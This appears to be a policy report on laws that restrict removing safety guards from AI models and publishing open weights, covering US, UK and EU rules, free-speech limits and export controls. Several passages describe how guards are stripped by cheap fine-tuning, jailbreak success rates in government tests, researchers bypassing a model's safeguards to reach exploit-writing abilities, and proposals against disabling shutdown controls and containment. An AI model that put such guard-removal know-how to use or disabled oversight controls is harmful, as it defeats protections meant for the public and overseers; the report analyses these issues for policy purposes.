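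In October 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a popular program for downloading online videos, after the American recording industry complained under section 1201. GitHub restored it the next month after deciding that the program didn't break the law. A similar law on AI guards would probably keep removal tools out of shops and off some large websites, which would deter casual users. It would be less effective against free tools such as the one in the Financial Times test, because users need only one surviving copy.

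The comparison probably makes a ban on AI tools look more effective than it would be. Copying a DVD required a program that could break its specific copy protection, whereas ordinary fine-tuning software can remove a model's guards. That software has many lawful uses, so neither section 1201 nor Warner's wording would normally cover it. Banning specialised tools would make guards less convenient to remove, but people with some technical skill could still do it.

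Developers might also use a broad law against competitors. The printer company Lexmark sued under section 1201 to stop a rival from supplying chips for cheaper toner cartridges. It won an early court order in 2003 but lost on appeal. Developers could do little of this under Warner's bill, because it protects only controls against child abuse imagery. If a later law protected every guard, a developer could threaten to sue anyone who adapted its published models.

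### How copyright law treats researchers

Section 1201 has discouraged legitimate research. In 2001 the recording industry warned Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, that he might break the law by presenting a paper on flaws in music copy protection. He withdrew it from one conference and presented it at another four months later.

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act has permanent exemptions for encryption research and security testing, but their conditions are narrow. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and since 2015 these have included good-faith security research. The temporary exemptions allow a researcher to break a digital lock but not to distribute a tool for breaking it. This is a serious limit because other researchers often need the tool to check the result.

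In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against a section 1201 exemption for research into bias and other harmful output from generative AI. It concluded that researchers' main obstacles were measures such as account bans, which section 1201 doesn't cover.

Warner's bill has no research exemption. A model's developer could sue a team that published a program for testing the model's guards against abuse imagery and explained that the program defeats them. The reduction for innocent violations wouldn't help researchers who knew what their program did.

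Researchers already face a more serious legal risk. Mithani reports that federal law doesn't protect companies or researchers when they test whether a model can produce child abuse imagery, because a successful test may create an illegal image. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, recommends a narrow exemption for such tests. The exemption could cover only a particular company's employees and contractors, to keep offenders from posing as researchers. That would suit large developers, but an independent researcher studying an open-weight model might have no such contract.

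### The UK's offences for image generators

The UK has gone further than Warner's bill. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, it will be a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence covers altered weights on a private computer. British law already banned the images, but according to the government's factsheet, it did not ban the models that offenders had fine-tuned to make them.

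The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, according to the official text of Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Part 5 also creates matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland, and extends the ban on possessing guides to child abuse to cover guides to making such images. Once the government brings these sections into force, it can prosecute someone for the model or, separately, for the instructions.

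According to the factsheet, the main offence won't criminalise AI developers. The Act contains no exemption for them, but the offence only covers things made or adapted for creating abuse images. A company that publishes a general image model hasn't made it for that purpose, even if offenders later misuse it. The same wording probably protects a person who removes all of an image model's guards to make violent or erotic art, unless the evidence shows they also wanted it to produce abuse imagery.

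A site such as Hugging Face would not commit the offence by unknowingly storing a banned model, provided it removed the model promptly once it knew. Police and charities could therefore get a model taken down by telling the site about it, without proving who made it.

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images of people of any age. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was made, adapted or supplied for that purpose, so a seller can't avoid liability by calling a "nudification" app a photo editor. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is guidance for police on the offence.

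A person has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the subject's consent. If a court decided that someone who published an unguarded image model had adapted it for intimate images, they would have to show that they took all such steps, which could be difficult because they had removed the developer's safeguards.

| | SAFE AI Act (proposed) | US copyright law, section 1201 | UK, child abuse images | UK, fake intimate images |
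|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a guard in private | Allowed | Banned for locks that control access, with exemptions | Banned if done to create such images | Banned if a reasonable person would see that as the purpose |
| Having the tool or altered model | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Supplying the tool | Banned if someone promotes it for defeating guards | Banned if designed or marketed mainly for breaking locks | Banned | Banned |
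| Main penalty | $50,000 or actual losses and profits | Damages; up to five years in prison for a first offence committed for profit | Up to five years in prison | Up to three years in prison |

The UK's approach to testing is also more developed than that of Warner's bill. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes a power to authorise people to test AI models for prohibited material without committing an offence. The responsible minister makes the rules, and Parliament must approve them. This protects testers the government chooses, but an independent researcher who finds a dangerous model isn't covered without permission.

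### The EU's ban

The EU has extended the AI Act's list of prohibited practices to cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse imagery or non-consensual intimate images, with effect from 2 December 2026. Prohibited practices carry the Act's largest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to these practices, so giving a system away under a free licence is no defence.

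The ban is weaker for open weights because it applies to an AI "system". The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A website that undresses people in photographs is clearly a system, but a file of altered weights may not be, so the ban may be easier to use against the website than against the person who supplied its model. The UK's wording avoids this problem because it refers to any information in electronic form.

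### Penalties for company staff

In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. It would create criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, shutdown controls, activity logs or containment systems, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Her article relies on CNBC's account of a summary from Khanna, not on the text of a bill. In mid-November Crowell & Moring still described the bill as one he planned to introduce.

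The penalties in Khanna's bill seem aimed at people inside AI companies. Stan and Crowell & Moring both refer to employees who disable safeguards. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* refers instead to "AI developers", which could include an outsider who alters a published model. If the penalties cover only employees, an engineer who secretly switched off a hosted model's guards could go to prison, but the bill would not make it a crime for an outsider to remove the same guards from downloaded weights.

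Company staff also disable guards to measure how dangerous a model could be, as OpenAI's staff did when they tested gpt-oss before its release. The bill would need an exception for authorised tests, or it could punish the people who run them.

The plan's proposal for a new federal agency could affect open weights more. The agency would license the training and deployment of the most advanced models and set standards for shutdown controls. As with the AI Kill Switch Act, developers could not publish weights if they had to be able to shut down every copy.

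### Could the same rules cover text models?

Rules on abuse imagery are fairly easy to justify because almost nobody has a lawful use for a model adapted to produce it, but many people have lawful uses for a text model that refuses less. Hugging Face's investigators needed one that would read malicious code, although they found an open-weight model that did so without modification. Researchers remove guards to measure how well they resist tampering. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions blocked by Chinese censorship.

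Perplexity's model shows how hard it is to define a guard. A refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre looks much like a refusal to discuss nerve gas, and the developer may have trained both into the model at the same time. An American law that protected every "safety control" a developer added could forbid Americans to remove Chinese political censorship. To avoid that, legislators would have to list the subjects that a protected guard may cover, such as biological weapons. But many removal methods weaken refusals in general, so someone trying to remove the censorship might also remove the listed guards and break the law.

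Congress could extend Warner's wording to text by changing the two definitions. The law would then cover companies that sell guard removal and people who advertise free tools for it, but private removal would remain legal. The law would also cover researchers who publish their methods so that others can check them, unless Congress added an exemption.

A law could instead follow the UK's approach and forbid adapting a model for certain purposes, such as making biological weapons. That would work for a model fine-tuned on weapons research, but someone who removed a model's refusals in general could say, often truthfully, that they had no such purpose. A prosecutor would also struggle to prove a criminal purpose for most of the applications that 10a Labs found, since it judged them ambiguous.

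British law already has an offence covering the supply of hacking tools. Since 2008, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act has made it a crime to make or supply a program or electronic data intending that someone will use it for hacking, or to supply it believing that such use is likely. Weights are electronic data, so the offence could apply to someone who supplies an unguarded model to a criminal gang. It would be much harder to apply to someone who posts a general-purpose model for thousands of strangers, because the prosecution would have to prove what that person intended or believed.

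The UK has begun to consider text in its rules on child abuse. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explains that the power to authorise tests would extend beyond images to other material, such as advice on grooming techniques. However, the new offence for altered models still covers only image generators. A prosecutor might try to use the ban on guides to child abuse against someone with a text model that gives such advice. The Scottish version of the ban defines an "item" as anything in which information of any kind is recorded, which could include a file of weights. But many ordinary models could give some of that advice once their guards were removed, so if a court accepted the argument, a very large number of people might have to rely on the defence of having a legitimate reason.

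Licensing people to remove guards would avoid some of these arguments about purpose. A government could authorise universities, security companies and AI developers to do it, much as the UK plans to do for tests of image models. But defenders can need an unguarded model at short notice, and a small company or hospital under attack probably wouldn't already have a licence.

American prosecutors are more flexible about hacking. Mithani notes that in 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. Researchers don't need advance permission, but a later administration can withdraw the policy. It also wouldn't stop the private lawsuits that Warner's bill relies on. A ban covering text models would therefore need a research exemption written into the law, and the exemption would have to cover sharing tools with other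 researchers.

The most workable offence for text models would probably be supplying an altered model or a removal tool while knowing that the recipient plans a serious crime. This would not affect researchers and ordinary users, but most of the unguarded models on Hugging Face would remain legal.

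## Could limits on publishing weights survive in court and be enforced?

American courts would probably uphold a narrow, well-drafted limit on publishing dangerous weights, but no court seems to have ruled on one. A government could enforce such a limit fairly well against developers in its own country and against large websites, but hardly at all against people who already have a copy. The United States matters most because its protections for speech are unusually strong, and because Hugging Face, GitHub and the largest cloud companies outside China are American.

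### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from restricting speech, with limited exceptions. People who think it protects weights usually start from the encryption cases of the 1990s. American export rules then treated strong encryption software much like a weapon, so anyone who wanted to post it online, where foreigners could get it, needed a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The judges held that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to exchange ideas.

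The Bernstein ruling doesn't bind other courts. The appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges must also consider what the code can do. In 2001, a third court accepted that the DVD-unlocking program DeCSS was partly speech, but still upheld the order against the magazine that had published it because the law was aimed at the program's function.

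Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training a model but not the weights, because engineers write, read and discuss the algorithms but nobody debates a trillion parameters one by one. The paper compares weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, which the Bernstein court chose not to protect. Aaron Scher of MIRI supervised the paper, and MIRI calls it a starting point because constitutional law is outside its expertise.

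Legal specialists had reached much the same view earlier. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, contrasts source code, which people use to express ideas to each other, with weights, which work mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an essay about California's SB 1047, adds that no person writes or can read the weights, so they can hardly convey a message from one person to another.

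The opposing argument relies more on what a model produces. Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech because developers build them from human expression to model it. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) appeals to the public's right to receive information and developers' right of editorial control. *The online 'safety' trap*, published in the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, describes models as expressive tools that reflect choices about training, design and safety guards.

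If choosing a model's guards is expression, so is removing them. Perplexity was expressing a view when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to discuss subjects that Chinese censors forbid. Most people who remove refusals have no such message, but a law against all modification would also cover Perplexity, and a judge might strike it down for that reason.

### How strict would a court be?

Even if a court found that model weights are partly speech, it might still uphold a limit on publishing them. How much the government has to prove depends on what the limit is aimed at.

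| How the court sees the limit | What the government must show | Likely result for a narrow safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| It restricts no speech | A reasonable purpose | Upheld |
| It targets what a model can do and affects speech only as a side effect | An important purpose, without restricting much more speech than necessary ("intermediate scrutiny") | Probably upheld |
| It targets the content of a model's output | A compelling purpose and a rule drawn narrowly to serve it ("strict scrutiny") | Uncertain |
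| It forbids a particular publication in advance | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm | Struck down without very strong evidence |

The *Lawfare* essay on SB 1047 expects courts to apply intermediate scrutiny, because the bill would have restricted weights for the dangerous abilities they give people. Mark is less sure, because a test for biological weapons has to examine a model's text, and a court might therefore decide that the rule targets content. He thinks such a rule could still survive. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government ban Americans from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful negotiation, reasoning that any help frees a group's resources for violence. The government didn't have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States.

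By the same reasoning, a limit based on hacking should be easier to defend than one based on biology. When CAISI tests how far a model gets into a simulated network, it measures what the model does, and the wording of the output hardly matters. The results would also be more concrete evidence than a model's answers about viruses, which may be wrong.

Even on the lenient view, courts would strike down some limits. The Lawfare essay gives the examples of a state that rejects every developer's safety case unread, or deliberately sets a standard nobody can meet. A law that required refusals to survive determined fine-tuning could come close to the second, since every model that Hossain and colleagues tested failed. But the essay argues that a genuine safety rule doesn't become unconstitutional merely because no developer can yet satisfy it. A state can ban outdoor fires in a drought even though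 the ban stops protesters from burning effigies. A legislature would therefore need to show that it chose the standard to prevent a specific danger.

### Is a licence to publish a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a ban imposed before publication rather than a punishment afterwards. American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would damage national security.

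In the main exception, a federal judge in 1979 stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. Supporters of limits on publishing weights can cite the injunction, but opponents can point out that it became pointless as soon as one other publisher had the material.

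A licensing system is less drastic than a ban, because the developer may get permission. Courts still worry that an official could delay for months or refuse for political reasons. When a licence restricts speech, they have therefore required safeguards, which Mark lists:

- clear standards for granting or refusing the licence
- a prompt decision
- a right to go to court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

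If a rule has nothing to do with content, the government may not need all of these protections. But nobody knows how a court would classify weights. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. These would slow the government somewhat, but the system could then survive whichever way the courts decide.

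The emergency orders in the proposed FRONTIER Act meet part of this standard. The developer could get a hearing, and a federal court could review a final order. But a provisional order could block publication for weeks before any judge saw it, and if weights are speech, review may come too slowly.

The existing federal review of new models would be harder to defend if a developer challenged it. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) points out that the government hasn't published the framework, so it's unclear even which models it covers. Developers who can't see the standard can't tell whether an official has applied it correctly.

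### Export controls and the exemption for published material

The government can also try to limit the publishing of weights without a new law, by using export controls. These federal rules restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders (Cremean, 2026). The Commerce Department administers the main set, which covers products with both civilian and military uses.

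These rules have a large exemption, since they generally don't cover published technology and software that anyone can get and pass on. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the exemption reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first rule applying export controls to model weights. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule required an export licence to send a closed model's weights to any country if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt, so a company that needed a licence to send weights to one foreign customer could have published the same weights without one. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) adds that the exemption depended on the model's licence terms, so a developer that forbade users to pass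 the weights on might have lost it.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The rule would have made little difference to open weights even without the exemption, because few open-weight models come near the threshold.

The government could narrow the exemption, as it has done for guns. Since 2020, export rules have covered files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine can use to make a firearm. A similar exception for dangerous weights would raise all the free-speech questions again, and the gun files are still easy to find despite the rule.

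### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or to give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another American company had warned officials about the models. Researchers had bypassed the models' safety guards and gained access to abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing exploits.

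Anthropic couldn't identify foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Officials had at first given it 90 minutes to take one of them offline, according to a *Washington Post* report that The Eternally Radical Idea cites. Two weeks later, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and the government later lifted the controls.

The order worked quickly, but its legal basis was weak. Commerce had advised companies, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet isn't an export if the customer doesn't receive the technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power. One rule Commerce cited covers military intelligence in particular countries, such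 as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country.

According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce might defend itself by arguing that access to a model could eventually give away the technology, because a foreign company could use that access for distillation. But people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, and the export rules don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

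A software company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Free-speech advocates also objected. The Eternally Radical Idea's *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026) called the order a prior restraint, because Anthropic needed the government's approval to offer an expressive system. Since the government has lifted the controls, the court may never have to rule on the company's claims or the prior-restraint argument.

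### Where export controls can reach open weights

Sending someone a file of weights is much more like an ordinary export than answering a question over the internet is. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreigner access to weights probably releases the technology. A licence requirement for private weights would therefore have a firmer legal basis than the June order. Published weights, though, fall under the exemption, and their use can't be stopped by switching off a server.

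Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still help only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that many users have to pass through and a government can control. One is the period before release, when only the developer has the weights. Another is the supply of advanced chips needed to train and run the largest models. Cloud companies that rent those chips to foreigners could be a third if the Remote Access Security Act passed.

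Export controls on chips have slowed Chinese developers but haven't stopped them from publishing model weights. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers can make up for scarce chips with more efficient methods. Smuggling also weakens the controls. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that moved at least $160 million in restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. An August 2026 article in Just Security concludes that export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI when innovation spreads through open-weight releases.

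American export controls also do not stop Americans from importing models such as Kimi K3. The president has emergency powers over foreign technology, and in 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on them to ban sales of antivirus software by Kaspersky, a Russian company. But the emergency law, unlike export law, forbids controls on "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that limit in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok.

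Congress then passed a law in 2024 that required TikTok's owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The Court assumed that the law affected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data. Chinese weights that an American runs at home send no data to China, so the government would have to cite a different danger to justify banning them. But the case suggests that a ban on foreign weights would be much more likely to survive in court if it came from Congress than from the president alone.

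### Following a banned model through its copies

A government might ban a model because its tests show that an unguarded copy would be dangerous. The ban is easy to enforce if the developer is in the same country and hasn't published the weights. The June order took effect at once because Anthropic is an American company with staff, offices and revenue the government can reach. Moonshot AI, in China, could ignore an American order, although it might lose American customers.

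After release, the government's target would be the websites that offer the weights. Hugging Face and GitHub are subject to American courts. Federal law protects websites from most lawsuits over what users upload but not from federal criminal charges, so a ban with criminal penalties could force them to act. They could remove the developer's page in minutes and block exact copies automatically, because identical files produce the same digital fingerprint. Compressing a model or briefly fine-tuning it changes the fingerprint, so moderators would have to find altered copies by other means on sites as large as Hugging Face, which Gomes reports hosted more than two million public models by 2025.

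These sites mostly tolerate models without guards. NPR counted more than 6,000 copies on Hugging Face, many openly labelled, which suggests that the site doesn't prohibit removing guards in itself. Uploaders can mark a model as unsuitable for some audiences or make people request access. Hugging Face does act against particular models. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which its maker had trained on posts from an abusive message board, but other people had already copied it. Civitai, a popular site for image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Such pressure can work faster than a court order, but only on sites that need to take payments.

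Takedowns can fail even when the developer wants them. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link that let anyone download them through BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to each other. Meta asked Hugging Face and GitHub to remove copies, but BitTorrent has no central site to shut down. Some developers now use BitTorrent deliberately. The French company Mistral AI has announced several models by posting only a BitTorrent link.

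Cloud companies are a more useful point of control for the largest models, because nearly everyone who wants to run a model as large as Kimi K3 at a useful speed has to rent servers or pay someone who does. A ban could stop Amazon, Google and Microsoft from offering the model in their catalogues, and most businesses would then stop using it. It would be harder to stop a customer who rents a bare server and loads the weights themselves. Cloud companies don't normally inspect what customers run, and requiring them to do so would also expose data from hospitals and banks.

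Renters can also go abroad. Gomes cites a count of the areas where cloud companies offer AI chips, in which the United States and China together had 49 and the rest of the world had 52. American companies run many of the foreign ones, which extends American influence. The United States also has about three-quarters of the world's large AI computing clusters, measured by performance, so a ban there would make very large models scarcer and more expensive to run.

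Limits on publishing weights don't affect a copy on a private machine. Police could find it only by searching the computer, usually while investigating something else. They could then charge the owner if possession were a crime, as it will be in the UK for models made to create child abuse images. A possession offence may deter some people, but it doesn't help police find the copies.

A banned model could still be available on foreign websites. Alibaba runs a large model-sharing site, ModelScope, and an American court can't order it to delete anything from its servers in China. A government can make internet providers block foreign sites, as British courts have done with piracy sites since 2011, but users can get round a block by routing their traffic through another country.

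### Would only the law-abiding comply?

MacCarthy wants the government to ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment, but he opposes a general ban on open weights. The usual objection, which he quotes from the AI reporter Tony Peng, is that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse imagery even though some people break the law, and he thinks the public is safer as a result.

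He also disputes that banned weights would be easy to get. He thinks people would need a site such as Hugging Face to download them or a large cloud company to run them, and a ban could reach both. The ban would push the model onto the dark web, where ordinary companies and users rarely go, alongside stolen credit cards and illegal drugs.

This is right about the largest models but too optimistic about small ones. The LLaMA leak spread without a model-sharing site, and many people can run a mid-sized model without a cloud company. But a ban doesn't have to be complete to reduce use, and evidence from piracy supports MacCarthy on this point if the ban covers enough sites. When British internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, users mostly moved to other piracy sites, according to research led by the economist Brett Danaher. When the providers blocked 19 more sites in 2013, people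 pirated less and used legal services more. A ban on a model would therefore need to cover all the main sites at about the same time.

Whether less use means less harm depends on who causes the harm. Fraud and abuse imagery come from many offenders, some of them lazy or unskilled, so each obstacle prevents some crimes. A biological attack would need only one determined group, which would probably put up with a slow download from a foreign site, so a ban that stopped 95 per cent of users might not stop that group. Law-abiding users would lose nearly all of the benefit. If GLM-5.2 had been illegal in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators would have had to find another model during an attack.

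An open-weight model loses much of its advantage within months, so a ban that kept a dangerous model off the main sites for half a year could give defenders time to repair software. The delay would help much less if a foreign developer published an equally capable model in the meantime.

MacCarthy accepts that foreign developers, servers and customers are the real enforcement problem. He proposes cooperating with China, which already works with American police against child abuse networks and online scams. He would make access to the American market depend on passing the same safety assessment, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part. Losing American business customers would hurt a company such as Moonshot AI, but it would matter less to a developer that gives its model away and earns little in the United States. China's government also currently encourages open releases.

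### Could a ban make AI less safe?

Gomes argues that restricting open weights can increase risk if users have no supervised alternative, because they may turn to informal copies, foreign cloud companies, or suppliers outside Western regulation, where nobody checks what they do. Tech Policy Press similarly warns that broad export controls on models would push companies to places with looser rules and make it harder for governments to track where models go. Just Security also expects controls on open models to be easy to evade and to reduce US influence.

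The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites chip smuggling and a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity managers suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned. The survey didn't concern weights. It shows that people break such rules, but not how many more would have used the tools without a ban, so it can't establish that the ban made anything worse.

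The argument applies better to ordinary users than to criminals. A business that downloads a model from Hugging Face can see warnings, report flaws and switch to a corrected version. If the business turned to an anonymous copy because of a ban, it would lose all of that, and the copy might contain malicious code. Someone who runs an unguarded model at home for crime is already unmonitored, so a ban can't make that person much harder to watch.

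Gomes proposes supervising chips instead of weights. Future chips could let inspectors verify what kind of work they had done, or block large jobs that nobody had approved. Countries without the means to train their own models could still use open weights. An international body, loosely modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would check compliance.

Such chips might expose a secret training run or a very large deployment, but they would be much less likely to catch the removal of guards. Removing them from even a 70-billion-parameter model takes only about 20 minutes' worth of one H100's computing, so a limit low enough to stop it would also block a university student's coursework. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware and civil liberties are problems too. The chips already in data centres and home computers have no such controls, and they can run every open-weight model published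 so far.

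## How likely are such rules?

Rules that ban models for abuse imagery or require testing and disclosure are likely to spread, and some are already law. A general ban on releasing models without safety training is unlikely in the US, the EU or the UK over the next three years, and a ban on possessing them is even less likely. US officials considered strong measures against open-weight models in July 2026, but their main worry was that the models were Chinese, not that people could remove the safety guards.

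### Three aims that the debate confuses

Some politicians want American companies and agencies to stop depending on Chinese models. Many officials and the developers of closed models want to punish companies that train a model on a rival's outputs without permission. Others want to keep dangerous models that lack safety guards away from criminals.

People confuse these aims partly because Kimi K3 raises all of these concerns. Its developer is Chinese, American officials accuse it of copying an Anthropic model, and Kimi K3's guards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in government tests. But a rule written to address one concern may do nothing about the others.

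| Aim of the rule | What it would cover | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce dependence on China | Kimi K3, even with its guards intact | A copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss without guards |
| Punish unauthorised distillation | A guarded model trained on answers taken from Claude | A copy of Llama 3.3 without guards |
| Restrict models without guards | An unguarded copy of any developer's model | A well-guarded Chinese model, however its developer trained it |

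The Trump administration has treated openness and distillation as separate issues. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, defended open models and ordinary distillation but condemned large-scale, covert copying of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened the companies responsible with sanctions. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that in April, Republican congressman Bill Huizenga had proposed a bill that would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian offenders and consider sanctioning them.

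Kratsios accused Moonshot AI, Kimi K3's developer, of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, but Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that several people he spoke to didn't see how that was possible, since Fable 5 had been available for so short a time. Even if the accusation is true, sanctions would punish Moonshot AI for how it trained Kimi K3 but wouldn't strengthen the model's guards or remove any copies.

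A model's Chinese origin sometimes roughly predicts weak guards. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites CAISI's 2025 tests, in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get past its guards, compared with 8 per cent for American comparison models. But gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. The difference seems to come from the developer's choices, not from publishing the weights. This difference matters to a business that runs a model as delivered, but hardly at all to someone who plans to remove the guards.

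### What American officials considered

Officials had discussed limits on Chinese models in 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access to them without a licence. It also drafted rules against Chinese open-weight models under its supply-chain powers. The White House considered letting American companies host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Two security offices discussed an official warning against using them. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of these plans.

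Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that the model came within three points of the best American closed model on one widely used index. By then, some of the officials who had resisted limits had left the government, and the earlier ideas came up again.

The New York Times later reported that the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries had spent weeks debating what to do. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* lists the options as sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The administration dropped these ideas for the time being after technology companies objected, and turned to making American models more competitive.

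None of the reported options depended on whether a model had guards. A cloud ban could have made Kimi K3 harder to run, but it would not have affected small Chinese models on home computers or American models with their guards removed.

### The open letter

Small companies were the first to organise against a ban. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that more than 200 start-ups wrote to Kratsios and the Commerce Secretary on 22 July, arguing that a ban would weaken American start-ups and leave a few giants with a monopoly.

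The better-known open letter followed two days later. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X. Masnick credits Nvidia with organizing it, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists 25 original signatories, including Meta, IBM and the security company CrowdStrike. Microsoft says the list eventually grew to more than 270.

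Google and OpenAI did not sign at first, but did so over the following weekend. OpenAI signed but did not oppose all regulation. The Decoder, again citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both urged the government to restrict Chinese rivals on national security grounds. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role, and that China's progress was a reason for a national framework.

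The signatories also support some action against distillation. In the copy of the letter on Microsoft's site, they accept that unlawful copying of closed models is a legitimate concern and ask for targeted legal and commercial measures. A government could therefore act against a company such as Moonshot AI without contradicting the letter, as long as it didn't restrict open weights in general.

### Anthropic's position and its critics

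Anthropic didn't sign. In an Anthropic post published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepted that open models may carry more risk of misuse than closed ones, since nobody can withdraw them or easily monitor their use. But he thought stopping American businesses from using them would achieve little, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

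Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on chips for China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He said the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

His critics think these measures would have much the same effect as a ban. The title of Masnick's article claims that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* warns that compulsory tests and limits on distillation could greatly restrict open models, and suggests a commercial motive. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed-model companies of wanting the government to eliminate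 their open-source competition. One unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. The source didn't identify the companies, so this doesn't disprove Anthropic's denial.

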